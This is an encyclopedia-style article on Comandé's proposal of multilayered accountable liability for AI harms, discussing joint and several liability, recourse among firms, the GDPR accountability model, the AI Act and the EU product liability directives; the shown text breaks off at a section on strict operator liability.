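# Giovanni Comandé's proposal of multilayered accountable liability for artificial intelligence

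## The chapter and the liability rules it starts from

Multilayered accountable liability is a proposal in private law about who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. In *Multilayered (Accountable) Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Comandé (2019) argued that no single liability rule can handle such harm, and proposed several sets of rules, or layers, that apply together to the same harm. The principle of accountability joins the layers by requiring each firm in the supply chain to show what it did to prevent the harm and to pay its share of the cost.

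Giovanni Comandé has been full professor of comparative private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa since 2002. He belongs to the European Group on Tort Law, whose members work on common principles for the law of compensation. Several earlier works listed in his curriculum vitae (Comandé 2024) bear on the proposal. In the mid-1990s he wrote a review essay whose title translates as "From compensation to the prevention of harm". In 2006 he edited a book on precaution that dealt with new risks, insurance and liability, and in 2013 he and Luca Nocco published an article on proportional liability (roughly, making a defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss). He came to algorithms through data protection. In a 2017 article, he and Gianclaudio Malgieri argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "legibility"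 of automated decisions.

### The Münster Colloquium and the European debate

The chapter comes from the fourth Münster Colloquium on EU Law and the Digital Economy, held on 12–13 April 2018. The colloquium covered liability for robotics and in the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that exchange data. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) collected the contributions in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. Two of the editors were law professors at Münster. The third, Dirk Staudenmayer, headed the contract law unit in the European Commission's justice department, though he wrote in a personal capacity. The discussion was therefore close to the people who might draft a law.

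Comandé's chapter (pages 165–183) is the last in a part of the book called "New Approaches: Basis for Liability and Addressees". That part covers who should be liable (the "addressees") and on what grounds. The four chapters before Comandé's deal with product liability, the existing rules for robots, the liability of users, and insurance and compensation funds.

From its 2015 digital strategy onward, the European Commission treated legal certainty about liability as essential for the Internet of Things. Lohsse and colleagues date the start of the actual discussion to a Commission paper on the data economy in January 2017. A month later, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions that robotics and AI were expected to raise over the next ten to fifteen years.

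That resolution drew particular criticism for asking the Commission to consider, for the long term, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The robots would then themselves be liable for the damage they cause. In a chapter of Palmirani, Sartor and colleagues' *Il diritto digitale* (2026), Chantal Bomprezzi explains why lawyers found this solution illusory. A robot has no assets from which to pay. Someone could set up a fund, but it could compensate victims just as well without the robot being a legal person. Parliament itself dropped the idea in a resolution of October 2020. The remaining question is which of the people and firms around the robot should be liable.

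The Commission had not settled its position when the colloquium met. It published its communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, together with a staff paper on liability for emerging digital technologies, on 25 April 2018, twelve days after the colloquium ended. It had also launched an expert group with two branches. The first would help interpret the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 and assess whether it still fitted products such as AI and robots. The second would examine liability for new technologies as a whole, including claims between firms in the same value chain (those who supply, build, deploy and run a system). The Commission promised a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules by mid-2019.

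The aims were in tension, as Lohsse and colleagues acknowledge. Businesses needed to know which risks they faced and how far to insure against them. Victims needed fair and fast compensation, without which the public would not trust the technology. The rules were also not supposed to deter producers from selling smart products or users from buying them.

The editors end their introduction by recommending "a multi-layered sector-specific approach" built from carefully readjusted traditional concepts. The recommendation is their own summary of the conference, though "multi-layered" is close to Comandé's adjective. It is mainly about combining fault liability, strict liability, insurance and so on, sector by sector, and it does not give accountability the connecting role it has in Comandé's title.

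### The two Italian companion texts

Comandé published two other texts on the subject at about the same time, both in Italian. "Responsabilità ed accountability nell'era dell'Intelligenza Artificiale" is a thirteen-page essay from 2018 in a volume in honour of Roberto Pardolesi, a comparative lawyer known for bringing economic analysis into Italian private law. "Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità tra «liability» e «accountability»", which has a subtitle on the transformative character of AI, is a twenty-page article from 2019 in the journal *Analisi giuridica dell'economia*.

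The titles alone show the distinction between liability and accountability, which the English chapter can leave obscure. Italian uses *responsabilità* for both. Bomprezzi, for instance, gives "responsabilità (accountability)" as one of the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. An Italian lawyer who wants to separate the two has to borrow English words, as Comandé does. Liability here is the legal duty to compensate someone after harm has happened. Accountability is the broader duty to take preventive measures, to be able to prove that one took them, and to answer for one's decisions. The chapter's English title puts "Accountable" in brackets to present accountability as part of liability.

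The Italian texts are therefore the natural ones to read alongside the chapter for the distinction between the two terms. Later scholars describe how the same idea fared in Italian and European law after 2019, but their wording is not evidence of Comandé's. Bomprezzi also treats accountability as the guiding principle of a liability model for AI, but she credits the idea to a 2020 article by Giusella Finocchiaro, not to Comandé. The basic liability rules are part of European tort law generally.

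### Fault, strict liability and defective products

Tort law is the part of private law that governs when one person must compensate another for harm outside a contract. Its oldest basis for liability in Europe is fault. Under fault liability, a person pays only for harm caused carelessly or on purpose. For example, a cyclist who hits a pedestrian owes compensation if he was looking at his phone, but not if he was riding with all due care.

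Strict liability has no such condition. In many countries a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if they kept the dog on a short lead. Lohsse and colleagues trace the spread of such rules to the nineteenth century, when sparks from steam trains set fire to fields and forests, and legislators made the railways pay whether or not they had been careless. Similar rules followed for cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations. The usual justification is that whoever runs a dangerous thing and profits from it should also bear the losses it causes.

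Product liability makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, without proof of fault. If the handle of a new kettle breaks off and the water scalds the cook, the cook need not show that anybody at the factory was careless. Under the 1985 directive, the cook must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Product liability is therefore not strict liability in the full sense, because the producer owes nothing when a kettle without a defect scalds someone.

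Two further rules apply when more than one party causes the same harm. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, without having to work out each party's share. If two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, who loses €10,000, the pedestrian can claim the full amount from either driver, and will sensibly choose one with money or insurance. The driver who pays then has a claim against the other, called recourse. If a court puts the second driver's share of responsibility at 40 per cent, the first gets €4,000 back.

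These rules already overlap. After a crash caused by bad brakes and a late reaction, the driver may be liable for fault, the car's keeper under strict liability and the manufacturer for a defect, and an insurer may cover one or all of them. Layered liability is therefore not new, but it is unclear whether the layers still work together when the car or another product runs on AI.

### What AI does to these rules

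Since the 1980s, lawyers have asked who is liable for damage caused by software. The question became pressing in the 1990s for programs that concluded contracts on financial markets by themselves. The prevailing answer was that the program is a tool and whoever uses it bears the risk. According to Bomprezzi, the new element is systems whose output users cannot predict and whose workings they cannot easily inspect.

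Lohsse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a farm pump that connects to AI in the cloud, reads sensors in the field, and decides which plants to water, how much, and when to buy water at the lowest price. Such a pump could flood a neighbour's crop.

The neighbour first faces several possible defendants: the maker of the pump, the maker of the sensors, the firm that trained the AI, perhaps a weather service, and the farmer who installed it all. Any of them may have made a mistake, but it is also possible that none did and that the flood came from the way their products interacted. One known problem of the 1985 directive, according to Bomprezzi, is that devices can cause harm in combination without being defective in themselves. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, argue that development, deployment and use are not clearly separate stages,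 because the participants cooperate and create the system together. If so, a rule that assigns each stage to one responsible firm will often divide responsibility incorrectly. Joint and several liability helps the neighbour, but it applies only among parties who are already liable, and the neighbour still has to establish that they are.

Opacity makes this harder. A neural network, the type of AI behind most current systems, learns its inner layers from data, without engineers writing them. The Italian legal scholar De Mari (2024) notes that this makes its decisions extremely hard to understand and explain. An expert witness might have the pump's complete records and still be unable to tell the court why it opened the valve. The neighbour then cannot identify a careless act under fault liability or the defect under product liability. A pump maker that has paid for the flooded crop and seeks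 recourse against the AI firm faces the same obstacle, because it must show what the AI contributed to the flood.

The 1985 directive lets a producer escape liability for a defect that probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This is sensible for simple products such as kettles. Italian law contains the same defence, and Bomprezzi points out that a producer could invoke it whenever a fault emerged later from the device's own learning. De Mari adds that advanced systems can develop behaviour that neither designers nor users could foresee. It is less clear how often devices learn harmful behaviour after sale. Many suppliers train a system, freeze it, and replace it through updates, which an identifiable firm decides to issue. The revised directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and the EU adopted in 2024, extends liability to products that become defective through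 updates or through the lack of a necessary one.

The farmer could also argue that nobody can be held responsible for unpredictable behavior that nobody could foresee. Lohsse and colleagues find this highly doubtful, since the operator (the person or firm that runs the system and benefits from its use) created the increased risk by keeping it running. Their reply works well against an operator under strict liability, but much less well against a defendant whom the victim has to prove careless, because carelessness depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable.

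Finally, an AI system depends on data, both what it learned from and what it receives while it works. A self-driving car, for example, may rely on outside services for information about the road, traffic and weather. The 1985 directive covered "movables", which left lawyers arguing over whether software, let alone a stream of data, was a product. If a wrong rain forecast caused the pump to flood the field, it was unclear in 2018 whether the forecaster counted as a producer.

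This dependence has grown since Comandé wrote. De Mari describes foundation models, which a developer trains on enormous amounts of data without a specific task in mind, and which other firms then adapt to their own purposes. Training costs so much that a handful of large companies do nearly all of it, and they often keep their data and methods secret. A bias in one model can spread to many of the systems built on it. The firm at the end of the chain, which is the one the victim can find, may therefore have to pay for a flaw introduced long before its own work began, and then seek recourse from a supplier whose training data it has never seen.

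## Why liability rules alone do not divide the cost of prevention

Comandé's argument for supplementing liability law concerns prevention more than compensation. De Mari's *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile* (2024) summarises it, citing page 174 of the 2019 Italian article, Comandé's English chapter from page 175 on, and the 2018 essay.

According to De Mari, so many firms are behind an AI system that the law has to divide the financial risk among them exactly, not just find someone who can pay. Joint and several liability simplifies the victim's lawsuit, but it does not put the costs of prevention on the right firms. Liability rules alone therefore give firms too little incentive to prevent harm. The law also needs a way to split the total between them. De Mari traces the term for this, *divisione del conto* or "dividing the bill", to Comandé's 2018 essay, which concludes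 that any liability regime, old or new, is "only one layer (insufficient on its own)" of what these technologies require. De Mari cites other writers with similar views, including David Vladeck in a 2014 article on machines and liability.

Judging whether prevention costs are divided correctly requires a standard, and De Mari's summary does not state one. In law and economics, the usual standard is that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it averts, and that if several firms could avert the same harm, the one that can do so most cheaply should act. Comandé seems to need a similar standard, because otherwise an "exact" division might just mean shares in proportion to blame, which is a different goal and can produce different numbers.

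De Mari makes a similar argument against picking one liable party in advance. He says that a firm that the law exempts has no incentive to be careful. He cites a 2017 article on driverless cars by Antonio Davola and Roberto Pardolesi, who argued that if only the programmer were liable, the car maker would have too little reason to make the car safe.

### Four firms and one precaution

Suppose, in an example that is not Comandé's, that four firms are involved in the irrigation pump: a supplier of weather data, the developer of the AI, the pump maker, and a company that runs the pump for farmers. Each year the system has a one in ten chance of flooding a neighbour's field and destroying crops worth €300,000, so the expected loss is €30,000 a year. Only the data supplier can prevent this, by adding a second set of rain sensors that would cost it €10,000 a year and remove the risk. The supplier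 should buy the sensors, since they cost less than the expected loss.

Now suppose that all four firms are liable regardless of fault and share the loss equally. This is fairly realistic, since Article 2055 of the Italian Civil Code presumes equal fault in case of doubt. The supplier's share of the expected loss is €7,500. Buying the sensors would leave it €2,500 worse off, so it doesn't buy them, although they would have saved the other three firms a total of €22,500.

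More generally, a firm that bears a fraction *s* of an expected loss *L* will pay for a precaution that costs *c* and removes the loss only if *sL* > *c*. The precaution is worth taking whenever *L* > *c*. If *n* firms share the loss equally, each will therefore skip any precaution that costs between *L/n* and *L*. This range widens as *n* grows. If ten firms shared the loss instead of four, the supplier would save only €3,000.

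The result changes if recourse follows each firm's actual contribution. If a court would attribute the flood entirely to the missing sensors, the supplier expects to bear the whole loss and will buy the sensors. Recourse can work even when the court's division is quite inaccurate, because any share above one third gives the supplier enough reason to buy them. At 40 per cent, the supplier expects to pay €12,000, which is still more than the sensors cost.

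It can also fail fairly often. Suppose the other firms prove the supplier's role in only some of the cases, and the court splits the loss equally in the rest. The supplier then expects to pay €7,500 plus that fraction of €22,500, and a success rate just above one in nine is enough to make it act. The supplier has less reason to act if the firm that paid the victim often does not sue at all. If the supplier pays either the whole loss or nothing, the success rate has to exceed one in three before it acts.

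The necessary evidence is hard to obtain. Someone has to show that the rain forecast was wrong, that the AI opened the valve because of the forecast, and that the extra sensors would have corrected it. The court also needs to know what the other three firms could have done and at what cost. The pump maker, which is probably the firm paying the neighbour, has little of this information. The data supplier has much more but no incentive to share it.

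The example favours Comandé's conclusion because it makes all four firms pay regardless of fault. Under fault liability, the three firms that could not have prevented the flood would owe nothing. If the court found the supplier careless over the missing sensors, the supplier would bear the whole loss, and joint and several liability would make no difference. The incentive to prevent harm is diluted only when careful firms also have to pay or when the court cannot tell who was careless. Product liability can have this effect, because the maker of a finished product is liable for defects in its components. Opaque AI makes it harder for courts to identify the careless firm. The claim that joint and several liability misallocates prevention costs is therefore too broad, though it is plausible for the cases Comandé has in mind.

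### Contracts between the firms

The firms might also solve the problem themselves. The other three gain €22,500 if the supplier buys the sensors, and the supplier needs €2,500 to break even, so any payment between the two leaves everyone better off. Firms that already trade with each other could agree on a higher price for better data, or on a clause that makes the supplier repay any loss its data cause. If such bargains were easy, how the law divides liability would matter much less.

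Agreements about precautions are often difficult to make. The company that runs the pump may never have heard of the data supplier. A buyer also has to know that the precaution exists and be able to check that the supplier has taken it. Custers and colleagues note that even companies may not know everyone who contributed to the components they receive, and that some technology companies have much more power than others.

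Contracts can also divide the cost badly. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of technology, collected clauses by which the main providers of general-purpose AI limit their liability. Such clauses can be efficient, for example if the customer can prevent the harm more cheaply than the provider and gets a lower price in return. But if only the provider can fix the flaw, a cap on its liability has the same effect as the small share in the example.

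De Mari's account of Comandé does not discuss contracts, which seems to be the biggest gap in the argument as De Mari reports it. A defender could reply that some duties of prevention should be mandatory, so that no contract can shift them to a weaker party. Mandatory duties would need a separate justification, because they would override bargains between businesses even where those bargains work well.

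### Whether recourse is enough

De Mari defends joint and several liability by arguing that it was never meant to settle the shares between the firms. Under Italian law, the court hearing the victim's case considers the shares only if one of the liable firms asks it to. For defective products, the consumer code measures recourse between producers partly by the size of the risk attributable to each. The firms in the chain, not the victim, bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt or cannot be identified. De Mari sees no reason to change this for AI. He thinks the technology's complexity makes it more important that the victim can bring a single claim.

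If this is right, Comandé criticizes the wrong rule. Joint and several liability determines who pays the neighbour first, but the data supplier cares about what it will pay in the end, and that depends on recourse. Comandé therefore has to argue that recourse fails, which is partly an empirical question.

There is little evidence on how often those who pay compensation recover it from the party at fault. Custers and colleagues observe that an airline that has compensated its passengers can sue whoever caused the harm but rarely does, because litigation is expensive and can unsettle complex contractual relationships. They give no figures, but aviation should be a favourable case for recourse, since the manufacturers are few and well known and public investigators reconstruct accidents in detail. If airlines seldom sue, a company that runs irrigation pumps probably will not sue more often,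 because it would first have to explain what an opaque AI model did.

A study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), also considers joint and several liability insufficient where an AI system has many operators. It focuses on uncertainty about causation, whereas Comandé focuses on the cost of prevention. The two problems are related, since a court that cannot establish who caused the flood cannot divide the damages by contribution. But even if the court in the example knew exactly what had happened, the supplier would still not buy the sensors as long as the law fixed equal shares.

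### How much one firm controls

The cost of prevention may not need to be divided much. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) analysed how liability rules affect the incentives of producers, users and bystanders. They argue that autonomous systems shift control from owners and users to producers, which may justify shifting responsibility too. They also point out that products with many contributors are neither new nor limited to AI, and they think the EU's existing liability rules deal effectively with cars, which many firms help build.

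An argument that relies on the number of firms alone is weak when one firm controls most of the risk. If the AI developer controls 90 per cent of it, making the developer pay the whole bill is a reasonable approximation, and the court avoids a costly inquiry into the rest. Such cases are more likely because foundation models are concentrated in a few large companies.

But a car maker usually specifies the parts it buys and can test them before sale. A pump maker that connects its product to another company's model and to a live stream of weather data has less control over them. Buiten and colleagues acknowledge that components from different manufacturers may be incompatible and that malfunctions can be difficult to trace to their source. Where such an interaction causes harm, there may be no single firm that can prevent all of it.

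The question of how to divide liability arises even with only two parties. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) modelled a manufacturer that develops an AI system and a human operator who uses it, and looked for the division of liability that is best for society. The manufacturer decides how much to invest in autonomy, meaning the range of situations that the AI can handle without a human. The model supports Comandé's general idea that the division of liability matters for incentives. It is less informative about a chain of four or more firms, where the data supplier and the pump operator may never deal with each other.

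### Proportional shares for the victim's claim

Custers and colleagues would change the victim's claim itself. They define a liability gap as a situation in which legal liability does not match moral responsibility, so a gap can exist even though somebody is liable. They distinguish four types:

- Nobody is liable.
- The wrong party is liable, for example the human operator who happened to be closest.
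- Several parties are liable, and they escape by blaming each other or end up with disproportionate shares.
- Several legal regimes compete, and each party relies on the one that suits it.

The proposed remedy for these gaps is overlapping liability, under which each party with some control over the outcome should be liable to the extent of that control. A party's responsibility can rest on its fault, its ability to prevent the harm, or the benefit it draws from the technology. The proposal also separates the duty to report a risk from the duty to fix it. In the flood example, the AI developer cannot install rain sensors, but it might notice that the forecasts are often wrong and warn the supplier.

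They contrast this proportional liability with joint and several liability. In the example, it would give the supplier the right incentive as soon as its share exceeded one third, without a second lawsuit between the firms. However, the neighbour would be worse off, because he would have to collect from four firms and would lose the share of any firm that was bankrupt or that he could not find. Custers and colleagues recognise part of this problem and ask for procedural rules so that the cost of suing ten parties instead of one does not impede justice.

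Their proposal leaves the measurement problem largely unsolved. They concede that dividing responsibility correctly will remain complicated in practice, and they leave the details to the courts. They also warn that a firm might avoid learning about risks so that it can deny having had control. The data supplier, for instance, might prefer not to find out how accurate its sensors are. They cited the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the victim's burden of proof, as evidence that the EU was moving toward their approach. Bomprezzi records that the proposed directive has since been withdrawn.

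As De Mari describes him, Comandé is more cautious towards victims. He accepts that joint and several liability helps them and calls for an additional mechanism between the firms. He knew the alternative, proportional liability, from his 2013 work on it. De Mari does not say how Comandé would calculate the firms' shares, or what a court should do when nobody can establish them.

### Two costs in one bill

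The phrase "dividing the bill" is also ambiguous, because the bill could be the €300,000 for the ruined crop or the €10,000 for the sensors. Liability rules divide the cost of the crop, but they influence who buys the sensors only indirectly, through the damages each firm expects to pay. A safety rule can require the supplier to buy the sensors, whatever its share of the damages would be.

De Mari's answer to Comandé is roughly that rules on prevention divide the cost of prevention more effectively than liability does, and that compensation should stay focused on the victim. He agrees that liability alone never provides enough incentive for prevention. A producer may accept the risk of paying damages, insure against it and treat the premium as a business expense, but it cannot insure against a criminal penalty. Many victims also never sue, because they would have to prove their case.

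The disagreement is limited, because De Mari also accepts that safety duties can help determine the shares in recourse, though not as the only criterion. If the law had required the second set of sensors, the pump maker could point to the supplier's breach and would have a much easier case. But rule-makers would have to know about the sensors beforehand to require them. As De Mari says, they cannot foresee every risk, and liability also has to cover the ones their preventive rules miss.

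## Accountability as the link between layers of responsibility

In Comandé's proposal, accountability connects safety duties and liability, which could not otherwise cover each other's gaps. According to De Mari, in the 2018 essay he described accountability as the degree to which the law expects decision-makers to justify their choices to the people affected, answer for what they did and bear responsibility for their failures. He also used a narrower definition from earlier literature, the duty to explain one's conduct and give a satisfactory answer to an outside supervisory body. He counted rules that shift the burden of proof among accountability's typical tools.

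The burden of proof determines who loses when a court cannot establish what happened. A patient who sues a clinic over leaked records ordinarily has to prove that the clinic's security was careless, and loses if there isn't enough evidence. If the law shifts the burden to the clinic, the clinic loses unless it can show that its security was good enough. This gives the clinic a reason to document its precautions before anyone sues.

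Lawyers borrowed the concept of accountability from government and finance. Some writers trace it to William the Conqueror, who demanded accounts from his kingdom's landowners. Today citizens demand them from the authorities. De Mari follows the political scientist Richard Mulgan, for whom accountability is essentially a relationship with an outsider who is entitled to ask for explanations and impose sanctions. People also use the word more loosely, such as for a civil servant's inner sense of duty, but that would not meet the definition Comandé adopted.

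A firm can be fined for breaching its duty of accountability even if nobody has been harmed. Liability arises only once there is a loss, and sometimes regardless of how much the liable party spent on prevention. De Mari calls accountability mostly "vertical", because a firm owes it to an authority with power over it, while liability runs horizontally between injurer and victim. Shifting the burden of proof makes the vertical duty relevant to the horizontal dispute, since the clinic then uses the documents it prepared for its regulator to defend itself against the patient.

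### What the layers are

Comandé thought that artificial intelligence was complex enough to require several layers of responsibility, however good any one of them was. He described liability as only one of these layers, and this applies to new liability regimes as well as old ones, so updating the law with a better statute would not remove the need for the other layers.

It is less clear what the layers are. The passages that De Mari cites mention liability regimes, the principle of accountability that is supposed to divide liability, and "computational" accountability, by which the technology itself would help divide it automatically and verifiably. They refer to the actors only collectively, as the economic operators in the value chain who might be responsible.

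For the irrigation pump, computational accountability could mean keeping a log of each forecast the system received and what it did next (the illustration is not Comandé's). The log would make recourse much easier by showing whether a wrong forecast came in before the valve opened, but it would not make the neural network itself less opaque.

De Mari gives a more concrete example of layers, from EU product safety law. Since 1985 the EU has set essential safety requirements for many products and left the technical details to standards bodies. The producer of a machine certifies on its own responsibility that the machine meets the requirements, and must prove it if an authority asks. Authorities can step in before anyone gets hurt. If a compliant machine injures somebody, product liability may still apply, because a product can meet every standard and still be defective. De Mari calls this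 a multilevel system, in which accountability has operated for decades without being called that.

If he is right, Comandé's structure is less new than it sounds, and the interesting part is what accountability would add to the existing system. De Mari counts Comandé among the scholars who look for the answer in data protection law because AI systems depend on data throughout their life.

### The data protection model

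The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. For example, a clinic may be the controller, and the cloud company that stores its patients' records may be the processor.

Article 5(2) makes the clinic responsible for complying with the regulation's principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. To that end, Article 24 requires the clinic to take technical and organisational measures suited to the risk. The regulation mostly leaves the choice of measures to the clinic, which can use certification to help prove that they are suitable. The data protection authority can fine the clinic for a breach even if no patient has been harmed.

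Suppose hackers steal the records and a patient loses money to fraud. Under Article 82, the patient can claim compensation if an infringement of the regulation caused the loss. The clinic is not liable if it proves that it is not in any way responsible for the event. The cloud company is liable only if it broke duties that the regulation places specifically on processors, or departed from the clinic's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, they are jointly and severally liable to the patient, and a clinic that has paid can recover from the cloud company the part that corresponds to the company's responsibility.

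In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the Bulgarian tax agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. Hackers had broken into the agency's systems and published data on millions of people, one of whom sued over the fear that somebody might misuse the data. The Court derived the burden of proof from the accountability principle in Articles 5(2) and 24. A general duty to demonstrate compliance thus decided who bore that burden in a private lawsuit, which is the connection Comandé had in mind. However, the Court held that the break-in did not by itself show that the measures were inadequate, so national courts have to examine the measures.

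The victim must still prove more than an infringement. De Mari discusses an earlier ruling, *UI v Österreichische Post* of May 2023, in which the Court held that a claimant has a right to compensation only if the infringement caused them damage.

Italian scholars had disagreed about whether Article 82 imposed strict liability, partly because the old national privacy code treated data processing like a dangerous activity. In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst*, also in December 2023, the Court held that liability depends on fault, which the law presumes unless the controller disproves it. A controller that can prove it was careful therefore pays nothing, so if hackers steal a patient's records from a well-protected clinic, the patient bears the loss.

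The model also covers only part of the value chain. A company that sells the clinic its database software is normally neither a controller nor a processor. Even if a flaw in that software let the hackers in, Article 82 gives the patient no claim against the company, and the clinic has to rely on its contract or on national law. Many of the firms behind an AI system are such suppliers. This seems like a serious limitation for a proposal meant to divide liability along the whole chain, and De Mari does not indicate how Comandé would extend the model to them.

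### Whether the model suits other kinds of harm

De Mari objects to using the GDPR as a template for a different reason. He argues that in data protection, the preventive rules and the liability rule cover essentially the same risks, since a claim exists only where someone broke the regulation. Products, however, can cause accidents even when the producer took every reasonable precaution. He therefore regards data protection as a special regime and wants to keep compensation separate from prevention for AI products.

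Comandé worries mainly about the practical effects of copying the shifted burden of proof for AI products. The victim would only have to prove that the system caused the harm, but the producer could then clear itself by proving that the system complied with the EU's AI Act. A victim who would have won under product liability would then lose. Producers would also have less reason to go beyond the listed precautions when better ones became available, so they might take less care over AI than over traditional products.

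De Mari's argument is convincing against a rule under which a producer's compliance with its safety duties ends the victim's claim, but the burden of proof can be shifted without such a rule. A legislature could presume a defect whenever the producer fails to prove that it met its safety duties, and still let the victim prove a defect when the producer succeeds. De Mari's argument does not affect that version, and nothing he quotes from Comandé shows that Comandé prefers the one De Mari attacks.

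Comandé's position in 2022 was also closer to De Mari's than it might seem from the objection. In a letter published that year in the journal *Danno e responsabilità*, he wrote that responsibility in the regulation of new technology increasingly means accountability. According to De Mari's account of the letter, civil liability remains conceptually autonomous but becomes one of many parts of a governance structure with set goals and legal and ethical constraints. De Mari sees this as part of a trend for prevention to "invade" civil liability. Yet he recommends that the two remain separate while strengthening each other, and he cites Comandé's 2019 article for the mutual strengthening.

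The remaining disagreement is about whether compensation or prevention takes priority. Conceptual autonomy does not settle how a judge should rule when a firm has done everything accountability requires and somebody is injured anyway. De Mari would put the victim's compensation first. If liability is one component of a structure built mainly for prevention, a court might reasonably hesitate to make a firm pay when it had nothing left to improve. The passage De Mari quotes from the letter leaves this question open, although the choice between the two views probably matters most in such cases.

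### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

EU law now contains many preventive duties for AI. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some practices and places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Bomprezzi lists conformity assessments, technical documentation, an analysis of the impact on fundamental rights, and monitoring after the system is on the market. As under the GDPR, much of this work is producing evidence of compliance.

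Article 25 of the Act, which covers the value chain, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If the firms later argue about who caused an accident, these agreements could give the provider some of the evidence it would otherwise lack.

However, the Act also concentrates responsibility. Under recital 79, one identified provider should take responsibility for putting a high-risk system on the market, even if it did not design or develop the system. Bomprezzi reads this as making the party that benefits most from the system take the precautions. Having one responsible firm is convenient for a regulator, but it fits less well with Comandé's aim of dividing the cost of prevention among all the firms that can reduce the risk.

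The Act provides for fines but has no harmonised rules on civil liability. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have connected the Act's duties to lawsuits under national fault rules. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and would have presumed that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. Once the victim had established fault, Article 4 would have let the court presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The victim would still have had to prove that this output, or the lack of it, caused the damage. The defendant could have rebutted either presumption.

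The Italian scholar D'Alfonso wrote, in terms close to Comandé's, that the proposal confirmed the EU's approach of a multilevel liability system founded on accountability. De Mari was more sceptical, objecting that a defendant could avoid the presumption of fault simply by handing over the documents, whether or not they showed that it had complied. De Mari also saw no good reason to limit disclosure to high-risk systems, because a system that seldom causes harm can be just as opaque as a high-risk one when harm does occur.

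Di Gregorio, Turci and Gigola, in *The Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, also criticise the presumption of causation. They argue that it reversed the traditional relation between fault and causation and complicated cases such as accidents with autonomous vehicles, where human and machine may both have contributed. They think the proposal failed because it tried to govern all AI with general rules, and they prefer separate rules for each professional sector. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

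### The new Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, has become law, and member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Two people injured by the same model of robot lawnmower may therefore have different rights, depending on when each machine reached the market or entered service. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline cannot simply invoke the new rules against a producer.

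Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, and this covers AI systems. Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, subject to protection for trade secrets. Article 10 leaves the claimant's burden of proof in place but adds presumptions. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
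- The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

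The presumption about safety requirements is the clearest link between prevention and compensation in current EU law on AI products. Suppose the lawnmower injures a passer-by and lacks a sensor that safety law requires. If the passer-by proves that the sensor is missing, the court presumes a defect. If the mower has every required sensor, the claim can still succeed on the ground that the mower was less safe than people are entitled to expect, because compliance with safety rules is not in itself a defence. The directive therefore avoids the result De Mari feared from copying the GDPR. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably count as mandatory safety requirements for this purpose, although courts have yet to confirm it.

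Di Gregorio and colleagues doubt that victims will gain much. They call "technical complexity" vague, and report concerns that disclosure will be slow and expensive and will give claimants more information than they can handle. The presumption's value to victims will depend largely on how readily courts find that proof is excessively difficult. If courts demand a detailed technical explanation first, the presumption will not help the people it was meant for.

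The directive also does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the irrigation pump floods a farmer's commercial crop, the farmer has to rely on national liability rules instead. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in such claims.

The link to prevention is much weaker between the firms. Article 12 makes operators jointly and severally liable when several are liable for the same damage, and Article 14 gives an operator that has paid compensation a right of recourse against the others, in accordance with national law. The directive does not tie each firm's share to its breaches of safety duties. The rules on disclosure and presumptions apply to the injured person's claim, so a manufacturer seeking recourse from its software supplier cannot rely on them.

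The directive allows a manufacturer to agree by contract not to seek recourse from a small software firm whose defective component caused the damage. This protects start-ups from claims that could ruin them, but a small firm may then bear little of the cost of a flaw that only it could have fixed, unless the victim sues it directly.

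## Strict liability, a single liable operator, insurance and funds compared

Several proposals compete with Comandé's, and most are simpler. Some make one party pay whether or not it was careless, and others have an insurer or a fund pay. They differ in how quickly victims are paid, whether each firm has a reason to prevent harm, what has to be proved, and how much the system costs to run. Comandé objects to joint and several liability, but most of the competing proposals came after his chapter, so applying that objection to them is an inference from his argument.

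### Strict liability for the operator

Lohsse and his co-editors argue that product liability alone cannot deal with AI, because many of the risks depend on how people use a system and are hard to trace to a defect. Lawyers generally consider it necessary to make the user or operator of an ordinary car strictly liable alongside the manufacturer, and the editors would apply the same principle to driverless cars. They refer to Gerald Spindler's chapter in the same volume on user liability and strict liability for robots.

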